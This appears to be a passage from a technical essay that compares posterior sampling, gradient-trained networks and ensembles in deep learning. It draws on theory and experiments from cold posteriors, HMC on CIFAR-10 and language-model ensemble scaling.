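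Alexander and colleagues proved that as the model gets wider, random weights that fit the known data do no better than chance on the rest, while gradient descent still succeeds. The failure is easiest to see when the model is a product of two matrices and the data are some of the product's entries. Each entry is a sum with one term per hidden unit. With very many units, the entries of a random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so the known entries give no information about the missing ones. Gradient descent can avoid this problem because it tends to find matrices of low rank.

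Depth has the opposite effect, as the proofs show that random fits improve when the model gets deeper. The product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, because one direction comes to dominate. A deep model's prior therefore favours the kind of simple structure that makes missing entries predictable. In Peleg and Hein's image classifiers, however, depth made random fits worse, so neither result holds for depth in general.

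*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proved that a ReLU network drawn uniformly at random from those that fit the training data generalises if a much smaller network can represent the target. This extends the work of Buzaglo and colleagues to networks of any depth with continuous weights. The proof uses a region of weight settings that make the larger network behave almost exactly like the small one. The region is smaller for deeper networks because the effects of small weight changes can grow from layer to layer.

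Let the small network have width w and depth d, and the large one width W and depth D. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the limit on the error is

w × d × W × D / n.

For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product in the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights between its hidden layers. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the large network's width, although the number of weights grows with the square of that width.

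Madhow and Wang's theorem is compatible with the failure of wide matrix factorisation, because its guarantee requires more data as the network gets wider. If the width grows without limit while the amount of data stays the same, the guarantee eventually becomes useless. Matrix factorisation shows that random fits can fail in that situation.

Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong training labels, which the network must fit too. In their proof, they give the small network narrow spikes that reproduce the wrong labels and leave its output on most other inputs unchanged. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error limit is roughly W × ε, where W is the network's width, again ignoring logarithmic factors. At width 1,000, this limit is only informative if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

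### A simple rule that gradient training misses

Parity, which Dmitry raised in the chat by Lucius and colleagues, is a rule that posterior sampling can learn and gradient training can't. Suppose there are 50 binary inputs, and the label depends on whether an unknown subset of them contains an odd number of ones. Each of the 2^50 possible subsets has its own parity function.

A posterior sample needs a manageable amount of data to generalise. A network with 51 hidden ReLU units and whole-number weights from −50 to 50 can compute any of these functions, if we treat the bias as an extra input that is always 1. Suppose we sample from the posterior of a larger network, with 1,000 hidden units and the same 101 possible weight values. By the guarantee of Buzaglo and colleagues, about 333,000 examples are enough for the sample to have a test error below 5% with 95% confidence.

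In gradient descent on the squared error, the labels affect each weight's gradient only through their correlation with the rate at which the network's output changes with that weight. The 2^50 parity functions are uncorrelated with each other, so the squared correlations of any one function with all of them add up to at most 1. Its typical correlation with a parity function is therefore at most about 2^−25, or 3 × 10^−8.

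With 333,000 examples, random variation in an estimated correlation is around 0.002, nearly 60,000 times as large as the signal. The gradient is practically the same whichever subset is correct, so following it doesn't lead towards the answer. The network may still memorise the training examples, but then it does no better than chance on new inputs.

The problem is less severe when we know that the subset is small. There are only 1,225 pairs among 50 inputs, so the typical correlation with the parity of a pair is up to 1/35, which training can detect. Few practical tasks resemble the parity of a large hidden subset, but the example shows that a large prior mass isn't enough for training to find a function. Some partial progress towards the function must also reduce the training loss.

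### Moving within a basin and choosing between basins

The claim that SGD samples from the posterior can mean two things. The loss usually has many basins, which are regions of low loss separated by regions of higher loss. SGD might sample weights from the posterior within the basin it reaches, or it might reach each basin with that basin's posterior probability, and it can do either without the other.

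Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, analysed how SGD moves within a basin. With a constant learning rate, SGD approaches an optimum and then keeps moving around it, because each step uses only part of the data. Its positions eventually follow a stationary distribution centred on the optimum, and with suitable settings this distribution approximates the posterior in that region.

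Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that a posterior sample falls into a basin with probability proportional to the basin's evidence, which depends on both its depth and its width. They use this to explain why a random posterior sample often has a lower test error than the weights with the lowest loss, which may lie in a deep but narrow basin.

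For example, suppose two basins are equally deep, but one is 10% wider in each of 1,000 directions. The wider basin then has 1.1^1,000, or about 10^41, times the volume of the other, so a posterior sampler would almost always land in it. An SGD run that starts in the narrow basin with little noise may never leave. Even if it sampled perfectly from the posterior within that basin, it could still return a function that a true posterior sampler would almost never return.

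SGD would eventually sample basins in the right proportions if its noise were equally strong in all directions, the same everywhere and of the right size, as in Langevin dynamics. Real SGD noise doesn't have these properties, and crossing from one basin to another can take an extremely long time. Mingard and colleagues also stopped most of their runs as soon as the network fitted the training data, long before SGD could have reached those proportions. So if training samples basins roughly in proportion to their volume, this must be due to the random starting point and the early steps.

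Gradient-based training can get trapped in solutions that don't generalise, even when solutions that do generalise occupy much more volume in parameter space. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports this in experiments on grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it starts to generalise. The paper compares training to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a disordered glass. A training method based on the Wang-Landau algorithm removed the delay in generalisation.

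With little data, favouring solutions with more volume can itself lead to poor generalisation. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko found that networks trained on a small part of MNIST or CIFAR-10 ended up in larger basins than those of solutions that generalise better.

This fits the idea that training favours large-volume basins, with two exceptions. In a task with points on a spiral and in arithmetic modulo 97, training on the small dataset found basins smaller than those of the better solutions. The researchers suggest that many small basins with similar test performance could together have more volume than one large basin. Their method measures basins one at a time, so it can't confirm this.

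### If training only partly resembles sampling

Even the close match on MNIST isn't enough to derive a trained network's accuracy from the posterior's. About 2.3% of the SGD runs ended at functions that didn't appear among the posterior samples, so the total variation distance between the two distributions was at least roughly 2.3%. At that distance, the expected errors of the two methods could differ by up to 2.3 percentage points, more than the measured error of 1.88%. We would also have to know that the functions found only by SGD generalise reasonably well.

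The prior still accounts for much of the generalisation. For Pakman and colleagues' smallest network on MNIST, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, randomly sampled networks that fit the training images achieved 38% of gradient descent's improvement over guessing with 30 images, 77% with 300 and 83% with 600. For Peleg and Hein's networks with 16 images of two digits, the share was 71%. These shares depend on the network and the data, and nobody has measured them for large modern networks.

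The formulas for the gap between a sample and the average can't be applied directly to trained networks either. They describe a random fitting function, while SGD with a good initialisation tends to find functions with large margins. In the perceptron, a weight vector well inside the fitting region can be as accurate as the posterior average. Trained networks may benefit in a similar way, which would bring their accuracy closer to the average's than a random sample's would be. They could even be more accurate than the average if SGD's own bias suits the data. But a trained network can do much worse than a posterior sample when training fails to find a rule like parity.

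For the same reason, the accuracy of trained networks can make the prior look better than it is. The accuracy of random fits is more direct evidence because it doesn't depend on how training works. Peleg and Hein's random fits labelled 82.8% of new images correctly, whereas a prior that assigned every fitting function the same probability would give 50% accuracy. So even if training samples poorly, the fitting functions in these networks have very unequal prior probabilities.

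## Single networks against averages in experiments

On photographs from CIFAR-10, averaging 50 separately trained networks reduced the error from 16.6% to 11.5%, and averaging over samples from the posterior reduced it to 10.4%. These figures come from *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), which used an enormous amount of computation to sample from the posteriors of networks of practical size.

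### Sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Guess and Check is hopeless with thousands of training images, so Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape. The height at each point is minus the logarithm of the posterior density, so probable weight settings lie in the valleys. Each sample takes four steps:

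1. Give the particle a push in a random direction, with a strength drawn from a normal distribution.
2. Follow its motion for a fixed time in many small steps. Each step needs the gradient of the loss over the whole training set.
3. Compare the total energy (height plus energy of motion) at the end with that at the start. An exact simulation would conserve it, so any difference is an error caused by the step size.
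4. If the energy fell, keep the new position. If it rose by Δ, keep the new position with probability e^−Δ, and otherwise return to the old one.

The last step corrects for the simulation's errors. If a chain of such samples runs long enough, it visits every region of weight space in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

Izmailov and colleagues used a 20-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a different network to classify film reviews from the IMDB website. These networks output a probability for each class, so their posterior allows imperfect fits but gives less weight to networks that assign the training labels low probability. For CIFAR-10, they ran three chains on 512 specialised processors and kept 240 samples from each. Each sample took about 70,000 gradient steps and roughly an hour. The whole run used as much computation as 60 million passes through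 the data in ordinary training, while the networks trained with SGD made 500 passes.

They compared the HMC average with a single trained network and with a deep ensemble, which is a group of networks that start from different random weights, train separately and have their predictions averaged. They also tried SGLD, a cheaper sampler that adds noise to SGD and leaves out the correction in step 4:

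| Method | What it uses | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | One trained network | 16.6% | 29.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 50 trained networks | 11.5% | 23.0% |
| SGLD | Approximate posterior samples | 10.7% | 21.2% |
| HMC | Posterior samples | 10.4% | 29.1% |

The table has no row for a single posterior sample, but Izmailov and colleagues report that individual HMC samples were worse than SGD networks. A sample's error on CIFAR-10 was therefore above about 16.6%, and averaging the samples' predictions reduced it by at least six percentage points. If the labels had come from a network drawn from the prior, and if each sample gave nearly all its probability to one class, Cover and Hart's bound would limit a sample's error to 19.5%. On those assumptions, a single sample makes between 1.6 and 1.9 times as many errors as the averaged prediction.

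A posterior sample can be worse than a trained network because it usually isn't at a minimum of the training loss. In a Gaussian posterior, each direction in weight space that the data determine adds an average of half a nat to a sample's total training loss. With 10,000 such directions and the 40,960 training images used here, a typical sample would have a loss 0.12 nats per image above the minimum. SGD minimises the loss, so it avoids most of this excess. Averaging cancels much of the samples' random variation, so the HMC average can beat SGD even though its individual members don't.

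The individual samples were also overconfident. On some test images, the probability assigned to the right class jumped between nearly 0 and nearly 1 from one sample to the next, while the average prediction was well calibrated. A single sample therefore does far worse than the average under logarithmic loss.

A few samples give most of the benefit of averaging on ordinary test images. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), an HMC average on MNIST was 98.2% accurate with ten samples and 98.3% with 1,200. With impulse noise added to the images, more samples raised accuracy from 85.3% to 91.3%.

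On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average of the HMC samples did no better than one SGD network. Individual HMC samples are modestly weaker than SGD networks on clean images but much weaker on corrupted ones, and averaging didn't make up for the difference. Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the problem with a small network on MNIST. Under heavy noise, an SGD network was still about 60% accurate, while a single HMC sample was only about 20% accurate.

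Whether a single posterior sample performs worse than a trained network also depends on how that network was trained. In *Bayesian Inference for Large Scale Image Classification* (2019), one sample from an approximate sampler clearly outperformed a conventionally trained network on CIFAR-10, but only when the trained network had no batch normalisation.

### Cold posteriors

A year before the HMC study, however, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that their posterior average predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD on CIFAR-10 and IMDB. The average improved when they sharpened the posterior, and they called this the cold posterior effect.

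Sharpening means raising the posterior density to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. At T = 0.1, the sampler behaves as if the training set contained every example ten times and the prior were correspondingly narrower. As T approaches zero, only the most likely weight settings remain. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 0.1 gave clearly better averages than T = 1, and even at T = 0.0001 the average beat SGD. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

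Cooling helps a single sample, as expected, because the extra loss from random variation shrinks in proportion to T. It also helped the average, which is more surprising. If the target comes from the prior and the labels follow the assumed noise, no method has a lower expected logarithmic loss than the posterior average at T = 1. So either the sampler was inaccurate, or the prior or the noise model was wrong.

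Wenzel and colleagues first tested their sampler, which might have been biased because it was a relative of SGLD. They generated labels from small random networks, which makes T = 1 optimal by construction, and ran both their sampler and HMC. The two agreed closely and both did best at T = 1. This makes a general fault in the sampler less likely, although networks with ten units per layer are an easy test.

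Wenzel and colleagues also drew random weights for their CIFAR-10 network from the prior, and a typical draw put nearly all the training images into the same few classes. They took this as a sign of a poor prior, and changing the variance of the weights didn't remove the effect. But random draws are weak evidence of a poor prior, because the training data rule out functions that ignore the image. If such functions held 99.9% of the prior, ln(1/P(S)) would be only ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 higher than if they held none. Generalisation depends on how the prior divides its mass among the functions that fit reasonably well, which can't be seen in a handful of random networks.

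Izmailov and colleagues blamed data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each image. They reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues with and without it:

| Training | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, batch normalisation | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Augmentation, filter response normalisation | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| No augmentation, batch normalisation | 86.9% | 85.2% |
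| No augmentation, filter response normalisation | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Without augmentation, cooling made the average worse. Augmentation plausibly matters because the altered copies of each image carry extra information, while the formula for the posterior still counts each image once. Cooling partly corrects the count by giving the data more weight.

Data augmentation can't explain the IMDB result, because Wenzel and colleagues didn't use it there. Using HMC, Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 was the best of the temperatures they tried on IMDB. They also ran Wenzel and colleagues' code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with about 81% in the original paper. The effect on IMDB may therefore have come from the sampler's settings.

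A third explanation is that the noise model is wrong because of how people build datasets. Suppose three people label every image and the dataset keeps only the images they agree on. If a network gives the label probability p, the probability that all three choose it is p³, so the image should count as three observations. The usual formula counts it as one, and a temperature of about one third would correct this. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), such curation accounts for only part of the effect.

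These explanations don't exclude each other. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of the three alone, so Izmailov and colleagues were probably right about their CIFAR-10 network but too quick to treat augmentation as almost the only cause. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) adds that, in all three cases, a wrong prior or noise model produces the effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning that it follows the training data less closely than would be best for new data.

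The dispute affects the comparison between a single sample and the average in two ways. First, the average at T = 1 isn't always the best one available, so using it can underestimate what averaging could achieve. Second, an SGD network resembles a sample from a cold posterior more than one from the ordinary posterior. In the MNIST experiment with noisy images, HMC samples at T = 0.001 did about as well as SGD.

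In another experiment that bears on this resemblance, Wenzel and colleagues trained a network with SGD, let the sampler move its weights for 500 passes through the data, and then switched back to SGD, which recovered the original accuracy. Evidently the sampler had left the network in a part of weight space from which SGD could still reach a good solution.

### Did the chains cover the posterior?

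Bushnaq objected in 2025 that the HMC chains of Izmailov and colleagues hadn't sampled the posterior properly. The objection rests on R̂, a standard check that compares a quantity's variance across the pooled chains to its variance within each chain. If every chain covers the same distribution, R̂ is close to 1. For the networks' predictions, it was below 1.1 in 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. For the weights, most values were small, but some were very large. Bushnaq argued that good mixing of the predictions isn't enough, because the posterior is a distribution over weights. The chains might move between basins too quickly and spend too little time in the large ones, where the simple functions are.

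Part of the objection rests on Bushnaq's misreading of the paper as showing that posterior averages generalise worse than SGD networks, which would contradict the view that no method should beat Bayesian updating. On ordinary test images, the HMC average was better than SGD by six percentage points. It failed to beat SGD only on the corrupted images. Bushnaq's limit on the average's loss doesn't cover that case, because the limit holds only if the learner keeps updating on the new kind of data.

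Poor mixing of the weights can also be harmless. Two chains may stay in copies of the same region that differ only in the order of the hidden units. R̂ is then large for the weights involved, but the chains make the same predictions, so no chain needs to visit more than one copy.

The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Moving quickly between basins doesn't make a chain favour small ones, because the accept-or-reject step keeps the long-run time in each basin proportional to its posterior probability. The real danger is that chains fail to move between basins. If one basin has 99% of the probability and another has 1%, but half of the chains start in each and never leave, the combined average gives each basin half the weight. R̂ for the predictions would reveal this if the two basins lead to different predictions, and if they don't, the wrong weights don't affect the average prediction.

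No such check can exclude a large region that every chain has missed. Izmailov and colleagues concede this, and their chains didn't fully agree even in their predictions. One chain's most probable class matched that of the other two chains combined on only 94% of CIFAR-10 test images. Some of the mismatches are near-ties that a finite number of samples can tip either way, but 6% is not small compared with an error of 10.4%. The HMC figures are therefore good evidence about the posterior, but not an exact measurement of it.

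Later work has sampled for much longer, though from smaller networks. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) drew up to ten million samples from 10,000 separate chains. In small networks, the chains stayed in distinct regions of weight space. In networks with more units than the task required, the samples of individual weights from different chains merged into smooth distributions close to the prior.

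Their simplest example shows why. Take a network with one input, M hidden units and no threshold, so that its output is the input times

β = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_M b_M,

and suppose the data fix β at 1. With M = 1, the two weights must multiply to 1, so both are positive or both negative, and a chain can't pass from one case to the other without a poor fit on the way. With M = 100, only the sum has to be 1. Each pair needs a covariance of just 0.01, and any single weight can change sign while the others make up the difference. The separate islands join, and each weight on its own looks almost as if there were no data. The data still show up in the joint distribution, where Kobialka and colleagues found intricate correlations between weights.

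This makes it more plausible that samplers can explore large networks, but it also means that a histogram of one weight reveals little about the function. Kobialka and colleagues also measured how much each additional chain improved the average's logarithmic score. The improvement levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, both for a fully connected network on a regression task and for a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. In *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), combining ten HMC runs on a small regression problem added little to a single run. Both results concern the gain from adding chains. Each chain already contains many samples, so the gap between one sample and the average is larger than the gap between one chain and many.

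### Ensembles of trained networks

Nobody has run HMC on a large language model. For networks of that size, the evidence comes from ensembles of trained networks, which approximate posterior samples only to the extent that training resembles posterior sampling.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared language models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They measured the logarithmic loss per byte of recent web text and combined models by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities. (Averaging the probabilities themselves gave similar trends.) For one family of models, called Delphi, each group had three members:

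| Weights per model | Average loss of one model | Loss of three combined | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 447 million | 0.665 | 0.644 | 0.021 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.565 | 0.549 | 0.016 |
| 3.4 billion | 0.492 | 0.479 | 0.013 |
| 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.435 | 0.011 |

The gain shrinks slowly as the models grow. Across the families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, a model with ten times as many weights kept between 63% and 83% of the gain.

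Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put this floor between 0.26 and 0.33 nats per byte, and any loss above it is avoidable. With the highest floor, averaging an unlimited number of 9.7-billion-weight models would remove about 14% of a single model's avoidable loss, compared with 9% for the smallest models in the table. With the lowest floor, the figures are about 9% and 8%, so it is uncertain how much the share grows with model size.

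Either way, the share that averaging removes is far from one half. In an ordinary statistical model with plenty of data, a posterior sample has twice the excess loss of the average, so averaging removes half of it. Separately trained language models make largely the same errors, which averaging can't remove. For most of the ensembles, one larger model with the same total number of weights did better.

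When data are scarce, however, an ensemble can beat a larger single model. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), passing over them many times. Their best single model with 300 million weights had a loss of 3.57 nats per token, and an ensemble of eight models that size reached 3.32. The ensemble's probability for the correct next token was about 28% higher on geometric average. They extrapolated that even an infinitely large single model would only reach 3.43. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) also used repeated data and found that four-member ensembles had losses 0.12 to 0.20 nats below those of the corresponding wider or deeper single models.

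The gain also appeared in accuracy on tasks. Kim and colleagues trained an existing language model further on mathematical text, and average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose from 35.8% for one model to 40.6% for eight.

The gap between a single network and an average depends partly on which of the two the training is tuned for. The settings that gave Kim and colleagues the best single model didn't give the best ensemble. A large ensemble does better when its members train for more passes over the data with a weaker penalty on large weights, which makes each member overfit more and the group more varied. Someone who plans to use only one network can reduce some of this variation by tuning instead of averaging.

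The gap between a single network and an average also depends on how separate the averaged networks are. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split some training runs partway, so that the networks shared their early training. Splitting halfway through is predicted to lose about 63% of the gain from averaging fully separate runs. Methods that explore the posterior only around one trained network probably underestimate the gap for the same reason.

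### What the disagreement allows averaging to gain

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* found that two ResNet18 networks (18-layer convolutional networks) trained on the same CIFAR-10 data disagree about as often as each of them errs. The disagreement rate also tracked small changes in test error when the researchers varied the width, depth or batch size. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports such experiments for several architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Earlier work had found the same match between disagreement and error for networks trained on separate datasets. All of these experiments used trained networks rather than samples from the posterior.

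If the match comes from calibration, calibration limits how much averaging can reduce the error. The SGD networks of Izmailov and colleagues had an error of 16.6%. With ten classes, the limit of Cover and Hart implies that the average of a calibrated collection of such networks has an error of at least 8.7%. Its error also can't exceed the 16.6% of a single member. The deep ensemble's measured error of 11.5% is almost two thirds of the way from 16.6% down to 8.7%.

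For a network with an error of 2%, the same calculation gives a range from 1.0% to 2.0%, so averaging can reduce the error by at most about one percentage point.

Kirsch and Gal found that calibration deteriorates as disagreement grows, so we have to measure the gain from averaging directly on unfamiliar data. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the deep ensemble made about 20% fewer errors than the single network, compared with 30% fewer on clean images.

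### Averaging inside one network

A single network might do almost as well as an average of several because it already does some averaging itself. For example, Kaarel suggests that a trained network adds up the outputs of many small circuits. Suppose the network's output is the mean of k circuits' outputs, and each circuit's error has a part shared by all the circuits and an independent part with variance v. The independent parts mostly cancel, so their mean has variance v/k. Averaging over several networks could remove only this remaining variance, which with 100 circuits is a hundredth of what it would be with one.

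The measurements on language models don't fit the simplest form of this account. If the number of independent circuits grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model ten times as large would have a tenth of the gain from averaging. In the experiments of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the larger model kept at least 63% of the gain. Larger models may use most of their extra weights to learn new patterns instead of computing the old ones repeatedly. Alternatively, the circuits may exist but share most of their errors.

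The other version is that training teaches a network to output a posterior average. This is the central idea of Bayesian accounts of in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in their input. Suppose the training data are sequences of coin tosses, each from a different coin, with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n tosses, the prediction with the lowest expected logarithmic loss is

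probability of heads = (h + 1) / (n + 2),

which is the average over all possible biases, weighted by their posterior probabilities. After three heads in a row it is 4/5. A network that minimises the loss on many such sequences has to learn this formula, or something close to it. Its weights are fixed, yet its predictions adjust to each new toss, much as those of Solomonoff induction do.

This average is over the possible biases of the coin, whereas the average in the rest of the comparison is over networks. A single network sampled from the posterior over weights can carry out the first average well. Suppose that after three heads one trained network outputs 0.78 and another outputs 0.84. Their expected losses are on average 0.0034 nats above the minimum, while the expected loss of their mean output, 0.81, is only 0.0003 nats above it. Averaging over networks still helps, but the gain is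 very small because both networks already approximate the same formula.

If language models all learned nearly the same average over tasks, they should agree closely given enough context. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the disagreement between models of similar size from two generations of the Qwen family. It fell substantially over the first 16 tokens of context and then changed little, up to 32,768 tokens. The remaining disagreement may partly reflect differences in the two generations' training, but more context evidently doesn't remove it.

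Distillation can give a single network most of an ensemble's advantage. Kim and colleagues generated text with their ensemble of eight models and trained a new 300-million-weight model on a mixture of this text and the original data. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, which preserves 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best ordinary model of the same size. So a single network of this size can represent the better predictions, but ordinary training on the original data doesn't produce them.

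A student model can even outperform the teacher that generated its extra text. When Kim and colleagues used a single 300-million-weight model as the teacher, a new model of the same size reached about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary one. One theory they cite explains this as implicit averaging. A network tends to learn only some of the features in the data when several would each be enough to make a prediction. A student that starts from fresh random weights learns features of its own as well as its teacher's, so it combines two networks in one.
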